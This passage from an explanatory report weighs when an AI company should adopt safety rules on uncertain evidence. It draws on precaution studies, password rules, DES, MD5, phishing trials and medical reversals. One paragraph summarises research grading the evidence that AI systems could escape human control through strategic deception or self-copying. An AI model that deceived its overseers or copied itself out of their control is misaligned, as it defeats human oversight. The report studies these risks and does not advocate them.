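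By then the two sides agreed on a good deal. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the *Science* paper calls on policymakers to help scientists form a consensus, including about what remains uncertain. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, counts historical comparisons, modelling and simulations as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage. It also recommends whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) concedes that evidence and consensus often come slowly, but argues that the better response is to pursue them aggressively.

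The threshold formula supports the seventeen researchers on expensive rules that are hard to reverse, as the rise from 7% to 43% showed, and Casper and colleagues on cheap rules that produce evidence. Suppose the company cannot do its six-month study unless the assistant records every link it shows, and that keeping these records costs 1 a month. The records stop no attacks, but for a total cost of 6 they raise the value of the company's best plan from 540 to 750.

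They still disagree about costly restrictions on dangers that are serious but poorly understood. Requiring strong evidence for every such restriction would be a mistake, because under the formula, the certainty needed falls as the possible loss grows. But a company can't use Casper and colleagues' argument for process regulation to decide when to block a release.

One compromise is to agree now on restrictions that take effect when new evidence appears. Bengio described this arrangement, and Transformer, a publication about AI, supports it. The email company could decide today to make the link check compulsory as soon as it finds one real attack in its records. This avoids an argument later, but it helps only if the warning comes before the serious harm.

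Newer work has mostly tried to refine the choice between acting and waiting. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn, rather than wait for definitive proof or impose broad restrictions based on speculation. This approach resembles the removable rule in the worked example.

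In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) build on Casper and colleagues' argument and grade the evidence instead of guessing a probability. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory. The team rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports them but has serious weaknesses.

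No study scored well on whether its results apply outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to score well. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not hold every kind of risk to one standard of evidence, because some dangers would look poorly supported however real they were. For such dangers, they recommend investing more in testing, without dismissing the risk or treating it as an emergency.

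Grades such as "weakly plausible" help a company decide what to study next, but the threshold formula requires a probability, and a danger with that grade could have a 5% or a 50% chance of being real. The studies also covered only models released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the most capable ones.

### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads to many rules against dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a report for the European Environment Agency that expanded a 2007 study. They searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks.

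They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk was not real. To judge this they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
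|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on food irradiation, and extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did much less damage than officials feared.

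The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do, and also that officials had more choices than acting or waiting. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new strain that resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal, and it was more common among vaccinated people.

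One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have prepared the country without yet exposing anyone to side effects. The committee never properly discussed the idea in its meeting. According to some experts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected it during a break, because distributing the vaccine after an outbreak began would take too long. The objection was serious, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even with hindsight, that Ford was wrong.

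The review's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than its count can support. It found four false alarms in 88 cases, or less than 5%, but that number could rise to 36, or 41%, if all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless. Neither percentage measures how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 cases are rules and warnings that critics had chosen to attack, and most come from only a few publications.

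The definition of a false alarm also leaves out the mistake of adopting a rule against a real danger when the rule's burden, *C*, is greater than the harm it prevents, *rL*.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argued that the researchers had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Criteria like these could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published their list so that others could repeat the work.

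Even a reliable count of false alarms in government regulation might not apply to an AI company. Hansen and Tickner point out that court review, cost-benefit requirements and slow procedures stop many weak proposals before they become law in the United States and Europe. A company can turn a tester's worry into a rule in an afternoon, so false alarms may be much more common among its rules.

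## How security engineering's early rules turned out

Computer security is old enough that some of its early rules have a track record. The best-documented cases involve passwords, a 1970s cipher called DES and a hash function called MD5. In each case, people had to decide what to do before published research could settle the question. Researchers have also begun to measure whether common defences, such as training staff to spot scam emails, reduce successful attacks.

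### Changing and complicating passwords

For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months and include capital letters, digits and symbols. Journalists have traced both rules to Bill Burr, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies. According to *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), Burr's 2003 guidance recommended a change every 90 days. He later told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret."

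The guidance was more careful than the 90-day password rule suggests. The appendix on passwords in NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (June 2004) doesn't contain that rule. In the appendix's examples, users change their passwords every two years or every ten.

NIST estimated the strength of a password in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. If a computer picks eight characters at random from the 94 on a keyboard, there are 94⁸ possibilities, or about 52 bits. People don't choose at random, so NIST started from Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable English text is. It counted 4 bits for the first character and 2 for each of the next seven, for a total of 18. It added 6 bits if the system required capitals and symbols, and up to 6 more if the system rejected common words, for a total of up to 30. Six bits multiply the number of guesses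 by 64, but NIST assumed this benefit without measuring it.

The document said that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose", because administrators who had such data were reluctant to share it, and called its own method a very rough rule of thumb. It warned that people would probably meet the rules in the most predictable way, with a capital at the start, punctuation at the end or a dollar sign in place of an "s", and that if a system required random-looking passwords, people would write them down and stick them to their monitors.

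The appendix gives even less support for frequent changes. For accounts at the second of its four security levels, NIST capped an attacker's chance of guessing the password during its lifetime at 1 in 16,384. A 30-bit password therefore stays within that limit for 2³⁰/2¹⁴, or 65,536, guesses. NIST's example system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses in a row, so an attacker gets 2,190 guesses a year. At that rate, a user could keep the same password for almost 30 years.

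Regular password changes also predate Burr's guidance. The US Department of Defense had a guideline on managing passwords in 1985. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, reports that Eugene Spafford traced the practice to 1970s military mainframes that were not on a network. Cracking a password then took months, so changing it monthly could plausibly keep ahead of an attacker. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) also describes password rules as a response to past security concerns. The story that one official invented the 90-day rule is therefore what folklorists call a legend.

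Burr's guidance helped spread the rules about capitals and symbols. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* reports that the InCommon Federation, a group of universities, made the NIST guidelines part of its requirements for members, which turned a very rough rule of thumb into a binding one.

### How people responded to password rules

Some evidence against these rules already existed. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published a study based on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews. Half of the questionnaire respondents linked their passwords through a common element, and many users went from "name1" to "name2" to "name3". According to Bentham's Gaze, accountants at the telecoms company BT had asked for the research because the help-desk costs of password problems were tripling every year.

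Zhang, Monrose and Reiter were the first to measure how much this habit helped attackers. Their 2010 paper, *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether regular password changes do their main job of locking out an intruder who has learned someone's password. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users had to choose a new password every three months. After months of cracking, they had recovered 31,075 of the passwords. They used the 7,752 accounts for which they had at least one old password and a later one to guess.

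They then wrote a program that takes an old password and makes the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78". The program learned the best order for trying these changes from four-fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the rest. With 534 kinds of change and up to three in a row, it found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. That speed is realistic for an attacker who has a stolen file and can test guesses on their own computer. On a website that locks the account after five wrong guesses, the program would have got into 13% of accounts.

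Complicated passwords did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues scored the strength of each account's passwords with NIST's method and divided the accounts into fifths. The program broke 54% of the accounts in the weakest fifth and 22% in the next, but 40% in the strongest. The researchers suggest that people who had worked hard on a good password were unwilling to do it again three months later, though they did not test this explanation.

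The 41% may be somewhat high, because the study left out 2,622 accounts for which the researchers had no suitable pair of passwords. If the program had failed on all of them, the figure would be 31%. The data came from a single university, and without a comparison group the researchers couldn't tell whether frequent changes also made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

Regular changes helped somewhat, since an intruder limited to five guesses would still have lost access to 87% of the accounts. But even supporters of the rule accept that it does nothing against an intruder who does all the damage on the first day. For this partial protection, every user had to choose a new password several times a year. Sasse found organisations where staff spent as much as 30 minutes a day entering, creating and recovering passwords, according to Bentham's Gaze, although regular changes accounted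 for only part of that time.

Research on capitals and symbols reached a similar conclusion. In *Of Passwords and People*, Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues (2011) gave each participant one of several sets of rules, such as a minimum of 8 or 16 characters, and compared the resulting passwords. They found that several common beliefs about password strength were inaccurate. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* summarises findings that a 16-character minimum with no other rules was easier for users and more secure than requiring 8 characters of many types, but that some people chose long passwords that were very easy to guess.

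NIST changed its advice in June 2017, recommending that systems not require passwords to contain a mixture of characters or be changed regularly. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) turned that recommendation into a prohibition in July 2025, replacing "should not" with "shall not". It explains that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to respond to the rules with "Password1!", which attackers know to try. A system must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The guidelines cover federal systems, so a private company can still require changes every 90 days.

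NIST took 18 years after Adams and Sasse's study to advise against the rules, and 26 to forbid them. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that such rules persist partly because no observation can show that a security measure is unnecessary.

### The DES cipher

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) acted on private knowledge and got it right. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the data that its cash machines exchanged with a central computer. An IBM team designed the cipher with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had been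 defending against an attack that no outsider had yet described.

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and repeats the same operation for 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with some bits of the key, passes the result through eight "S-boxes", shuffles the output and uses it to alter the other half. An S-box is a fixed table that replaces six bits with four. Everything else in DES is linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could find the key with simple algebra.

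The attack that worried the designers is differential cryptanalysis. DES combines message and key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The attack exploits this in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way, and gets the target's machine to encrypt both with the secret key *k*.
2. The machine combines each message with the key, but the difference between the results does not depend on the key, because (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input.
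3. Some differences in the output are more common than others. For one particular input difference in the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs are possible, and 8 of them produce the same output difference. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur only twice.
4. The attacker predicts the likeliest difference after each round and repeats the attack with new pairs until the final encrypted messages differ as predicted. The prediction was then probably right at every round, which reveals some bits of the key.

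The defence is to make every such prediction unlikely to be correct. Coppersmith lists the rules the team followed. For example, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs could share an output difference. Changing one input bit also had to change at least two output bits, so that differences would spread to more S-boxes. The team put the eight S-boxes in the order that gave the attacker's most promising pattern the lowest chance of success.

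That pattern passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32. The chance that it survives two rounds is the product of these, about 1 in 234. An attacker needs it to survive 12 of the 16 rounds, which has a chance of 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion, so the attacker must get the target's machine to encrypt roughly 160 trillion chosen messages. If the designers had been less careful and the chance over two rounds had been 1 in 50, about 16 billion messages would have been enough.

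Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s without knowing about IBM's work, so their results independently test the design of DES. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they show that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker. The designers of FEAL, a faster cipher from the 1980s, described it as better than DES in several respects, but one researcher broke the original version with at most 10,000 chosen messages. The attack on the full DES needed about 16 billion times as many.

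### What secrecy about DES cost

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have alerted other countries to differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers. The designers stayed silent for 18 years, by Biham and Shamir's count.

Outsiders could see that someone had chosen the S-boxes carefully, but not why. Many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read encrypted messages. Coppersmith wrote the 1994 paper partly to dispel this suspicion, and argues in it that IBM had been hiding a strength. He helped design the S-boxes, so he is not a neutral witness, but anyone can check that they follow the rules he lists, and Biham and Shamir's results show that the rules work.

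Even so, the explanation came too late to restore trust completely. Coppersmith would not tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew of. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay still mention a "legend" that the NSA had produced the S-boxes. Their program builds S-boxes that meet the published rules, or even stricter rules, in about a minute with very little memory. This shows that IBM could have built the S-boxes itself with 1970s computers, but it doesn't prove that IBM did.

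Secrecy also left other designers unprotected, since the FEAL team could not defend against a method it had never heard of. An AI company that hides the reason for a safeguard to avoid helping attackers faces the same trade-off. Its staff may remove the safeguard because they don't know what it is for, and other companies may release systems with the weakness it prevents.

The design rules gave DES strong protection only against the attack its designers knew. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which uses simple equations relating input and output bits that hold more often than chance predicts. It needs only about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages. One of IBM's rules gave partial protection by requiring that no single output bit be close to a linear function of the input. As far as Coppersmith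 recalled, the team had no such rule for combinations of output bits. He thought neither attack was a practical threat.

The designers of DES protected it against a subtle danger that only they knew about, but its short key, which critics had pointed out from the beginning, ended its useful life. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about a day. Researchers proposed a longer key, but the government's standards bureau did not adopt one, even though anyone could calculate the danger. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

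### The MD5 hash function

The people responsible were slow to act on public warnings about MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. A signer normally signs this fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if two different files have the same fingerprint (a collision), a digital signature on one is also valid for the other.

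Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so a good hash function only makes them too hard to find. Biham and Shamir give the standard estimate that an attacker who tries about 2^(*m*/2) random messages will probably find two with the same *m*-bit fingerprint. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision this way should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or 18 billion billion.

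In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's central component, the step that mixes each block of the file into a running total. This did not yet break MD5 itself, because Dobbertin had chosen the starting value of the running total, and MD5 always uses the same one. But MD5's security depended on that component, so Dobbertin advised people to stop building MD5 into signature systems. SHA-1, which the US government had published the year before, was available as an alternative.

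Many organisations kept using MD5, but their remaining reasons for doing so disappeared over the next 16 years. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues in China presented collisions in the full MD5 function, which they could find in about an hour on a large IBM computer. Their method was a form of differential cryptanalysis. The colliding messages were meaningless, so a certificate company could still argue that nobody would want to sign them. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that objection by showing how to create colliding files that begin with different, meaningful text.

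In December 2008 Stevens, Alexander Sotirov and five others used this method against the certificates that tell a web browser whether a site is genuine. They bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL, a company that still signed with MD5. They had already used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare a second certificate that had the same fingerprint but let its owner issue certificates for any website. RapidSSL's signature on the first certificate was therefore also valid for the second. The researchers set the second certificate's expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it. RapidSSL stopped using MD5 almost immediately, which suggests that it could have done so years earlier.

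Microsoft had not removed MD5 everywhere. In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had found a Microsoft licensing service that still issued certificates signed using MD5, and forged one that made their program look like a genuine Windows update. Stevens examined the forgery and concluded that they had used their own unpublished collision method. As with DES, some people had known more than the published research contained, but this time they used that knowledge to attack.

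By the threshold formula, the owners of new systems should have acted in 1996. A developer who had not yet built a system could choose SHA-1 over MD5 with almost no extra work, so even a small chance that Dobbertin's result would lead to forgeries was enough to justify a rule. Replacing MD5 in existing systems took more work, so waiting was easier to defend there until 2004.

This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many theoretical weaknesses, such as DES's vulnerability to linear cryptanalysis, never lead to real attacks. A rule against MD5 also had to cover the right uses. The North Carolina passwords were stored as MD5 fingerprints, but collisions don't help anyone guess a password. The passwords were easy to crack because people had chosen predictable ones and MD5 is fast enough to test guesses in bulk.

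The industry reacted somewhat better when SHA-1 weakened. Wang and colleagues described a theoretical attack in 2005, and Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before researchers published the first collision.

### Measurements of common defences

Security staff now have better evidence about some everyday defences, and it does not always support what they require. Many organisations make employees take training on phishing, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training in a randomised controlled trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to no training or to different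 kinds of training that appeared as soon as someone clicked a bad link.

On average, training reduced the share of people who fell for an email by only 1.7 percentage points. The email's content mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. The researchers also found no significant link between recently taking the organisation's compulsory annual course and resisting the emails.

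One reason may be that people hardly looked at the training. In about three-quarters of cases, they spent a minute or less on the page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because employees were offered the training at random but chose whether to finish it. Careful people may be more likely both to finish the training and to avoid falling for the email.

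The trial took place at one organisation and counted clicks rather than break-ins, but it still casts serious doubt on the rule. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one bad link, and an attacker may need only one employee to click. A company could probably gain more by limiting the damage a click can do.

Most other defences have not been tested in randomised trials. In *Evidence-Based Cybersecurity Policy?*, Woods and Seymour reviewed studies that tried to measure which defences work, including some based on insurance claims. Reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach from the internet was usually the most effective defence, followed by installing security updates quickly. Practitioners had long recommended both, so their advice did well here. However, most of this evidence is observational. Firms that update quickly may also have more money and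 better staff, which would make updates look more effective than they are.

Woods and Seymour also found that how well an organisation implements a defence matters more than whether it has one. For example, multifactor authentication protects individual accounts well, but it helps an organisation much less if some accounts don't use it, because attackers can target those. They concluded that laws requiring specific defences are unlikely to reduce risk much.

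Details of the design can matter just as much. Temoshok and colleagues describe a second check in which the user compares two codes and approves the login on a phone. Attackers sent people so many requests that some might approve one just to make the requests stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and instead requires users to transfer a code between the two devices. A requirement to "use multifactor authentication" would have allowed both methods.

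### What separated the good rules from the bad

These cases are famous for how they ended, so they can't show how often early rules succeed. A fairer comparison is possible within Burr's guidance, because the same people wrote all of its rules at the same time with the same lack of data. Some of them lasted:

| Rule | 2004 guideline | 2025 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mix of characters | Counted as 6 extra bits | Forbidden |
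| Require regular changes | One way to limit an attacker's total guesses | Forbidden without evidence of theft |
| Reject common passwords | Counted as up to 6 extra bits | Compulsory |
| Limit wrong guesses | Part of the worked examples | Compulsory |
| Set a minimum length | 8 characters in the main example | 15 characters, or 8 alongside a second check |

The limit on guesses works whatever password the user picks, because the system enforces it without the user's help. An S-box also does the same thing every time. When a system rejects common passwords, users can still choose a trivial variation, but the rule removes the guesses an attacker would try first. The rules about mixed characters and regular changes only helped if users responded with something unpredictable, and NIST had already written that they probably wouldn't. Phishing training has a similar weakness, since it depends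 on busy people changing their habits.

How well a rule turned out also depended on how precisely people understood the danger. Zhang and colleagues accept the basic argument for changing passwords, which is that a change forces an intruder to take additional steps. But nobody had measured how hard those steps were, and for many accounts they took a few seconds. IBM's team, by contrast, could calculate how each design rule affected a particular attack, and Dobbertin could point to a specific failure and the uses of MD5 it threatened. None of them had a published study of real attacks, so a company can sometimes make a good rule without one if its testers can work out what the rule does to the attacker.

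The check on links in the email assistant has several of these advantages. It runs in ordinary software, and testers can count the attacks it stops. But customers can work around it, as they did with password rules. They can copy a blocked link into their browser. If half of them did, a check that stops 70% of attacks in the laboratory would prevent only 35% in practice. The company should therefore test the check with customers as well as against attacks.

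## How medicine has treated practice ahead of trials

Doctors have tested far more of their accepted practices in controlled trials than security engineers have, so the results of those trials give a rough idea of how often accepted practices turn out to be wrong. Medicine also has formal methods for giving advice when evidence is weak and for allowing a treatment while researchers collect better evidence.

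### How often trials overturn accepted practice

For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors had already adopted. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

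Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so a 40% reversal rate among tested practices doesn't mean that 40% of accepted medicine is useless. If 100 of 1,000 practices were useless, and researchers tested 60 of those and 90 of the 900 sound ones, then 60 of the 150 tests, or 40%, would end in a reversal, even though only 10% of the practices were useless. Editors may also prefer striking results. In the same journal, new treatments beat the old ones in 77% of the articles about them, which is probably higher than the share for new treatments in general.

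Other samples give lower figures. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* reports 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 in 495, or 13%, for cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Some reversals may be mistaken. Systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question, had confirmed only 209 of the 396. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one.

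In every sample, trials overturned practices that doctors had already adopted, so wide use is weak evidence that a practice works. But the samples differ too much for an AI company to use any of these percentages as the chance that one of its own practices is wrong.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than other patients to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, on the reasonable theory that this would also prevent the deaths.

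A pilot study of 500 patients, which ended in July 1986, showed that a proper trial was practical but, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full trial began in June 1987, with a design that favoured the drugs. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked with a portable monitor whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only the 1,727 patients (75%) for whom it did went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo.

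After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped using those two drugs and continued with a third, moricizine (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

A doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths without a trial. Among 20 such patients, an average of about 1.5 would die with the drugs and 0.6 without them, and the heart monitor would show that the treatment was working.

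The extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but neither fact showed what the drugs would do to patients. AI developers rely on a similar substitute when they measure how many attacks a filter stops in the laboratory and assume that customers will be safer. The company with the email assistant should therefore count the customers who lose money to scams as well as the links that its check blocks.

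### Laying infants on their fronts

For decades, many books told parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 texts on infant care with the research available at the time. The 1955 edition of Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs, and the 1956 edition recommended their fronts. Spock later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. This was plausible, but nobody had tested it.

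By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with healthy babies from the same communities. Gilbert and colleagues combined the two and found that the odds of death were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. Yet books continued to recommend front sleeping until 1988, and Britain's "Back to Sleep" campaign began only in 1991. After such campaigns, SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries.

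Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the bad advice led to about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The estimate for England and Wales is crude because it assumes that, without the advice, the death rate would have been the same throughout those years as it was just after the campaign.

Researchers missed the danger of babies sleeping on their fronts partly because nobody combined the two early studies. No further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several teams had collected data on it. One researcher found that 85% of SIDS victims in a large American study had been lying on their fronts, but claimed, without giving figures, that healthy babies slept that way just as often.

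The advice also made its harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS anyway, so while doctors recommended front sleeping, many low-risk babies slept that way. Front sleeping appeared to multiply the odds of death by 3 in studies from that period and by 6.9 in studies from after the advice changed. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect, though they note that parents' inaccurate answers could also have contributed. An AI company could misjudge a new safeguard in the same way if its most careful customers turn it on first. Few of them would have fallen for a scam anyway, so even a useless safeguard would look effective.

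The two observational studies available in 1970 did not prove that front sleeping was deadly. But turning a baby onto its back is easy, and there was no clear evidence that back sleeping caused choking, so under the threshold formula even a modest chance that front sleeping was deadly would have justified new advice. Gilbert and colleagues add that if doctors had thought the evidence too weak to change their advice, it should at least have led to more research.

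### The thalidomide letter

In December 1961 The Lancet printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies are born with abnormalities, but that he had recently seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. The deformities he described included shortened limb bones, and he asked whether other readers had seen the same.

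McBride was right, and his letter was better evidence than most anecdotes. It compared two rates whose ratio, about 13, is above the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues later suggested. He gave no counts, but if he had seen, say, 3 affected babies among 15, the chance of at least that many at the usual rate would have been about 1 in 750. The deformities were also unusual enough to point to a common cause, and a distinctive injury can make a case report convincing by itself.

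The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently reached the same conclusion. Thalidomide's German maker and British distributor withdrew it shortly before McBride's letter appeared, without waiting for a controlled study. By then the drug had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children. Withdrawing it early had little downside because doctors had other sedatives.

McBride's later career shows why a company should judge each warning separately, even from someone who was right before. He testified against Debendox, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after many lawsuits, but large studies found no increase in birth defects, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. In 1993 an Australian tribunal struck McBride off the medical register for falsifying data in an experiment on another drug.

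### The surgical checklist

Hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist on promising early evidence. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in The New England Journal of Medicine on the checklist's use at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

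David Urbach and colleagues looked for the same effect across Ontario, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist. Their 2014 paper, in the same journal, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

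Defenders of the checklist, such as the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, replied that many Ontario teams had probably ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The hospitals reported their own compliance, usually as nearly perfect, and three months is a short time to change a surgical team's habits. Sceptics replied that the first study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the fall in deaths could have come from other improvements or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with than in the first study.

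The Ontario study rules out a repeat of the first result, in which deaths almost halved, but it doesn't show that the checklist is useless. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Both explanations could be true, since a checklist may help a team that wants to use it and do little for one that has to. If an AI company requires a safety checklist before each release, it should look at what teams do differently, because completed forms are weak evidence that the checklist changed anything.

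### Rating evidence and advice separately

Many medical guideline panels now use a system called GRADE, which rates the evidence for a treatment separately from the advice about it. The panel first rates its confidence in each effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists the reasons a panel can then move the rating up or down. It may lower the rating if the studies disagree or are only indirectly relevant, for example because they involved different patients, and raise it if the effect is very large or increases with the dose. A panel using GRADE to assess evidence about current AI models would lower its rating for tests on last year's model, because they are only indirectly relevant.

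The panel then decides whether its advice should be strong or weak. Advice is strong if nearly everyone who understood the facts would choose the same option, and weak if their choices would vary. The decision depends on confidence in the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients' priorities vary, and cost (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013, *GRADE guidelines*).

Panels that agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the advice. In one of the paper's examples, giving certain surgical patients drugs called beta-blockers prevents about 15 heart attacks per 1,000 patients but causes about 5 strokes. A panel that considers a stroke more than three times as bad as a heart attack should advise against the drugs, while one that considers it only twice as bad should recommend them. An AI company must similarly judge how many blocked harmless links are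 as bad as one successful scam.

Advice on hormone replacement therapy shows what can happen when a panel is too confident. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that the therapy greatly reduced heart disease in women after the menopause, while equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Guideline panels recommended the therapy, and doctors took the recommendation to be strong. Trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. Andrews and colleagues argue that the recommendation should have been weak, because more cautious women would then have declined the treatment.

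### When weak evidence justifies strong advice

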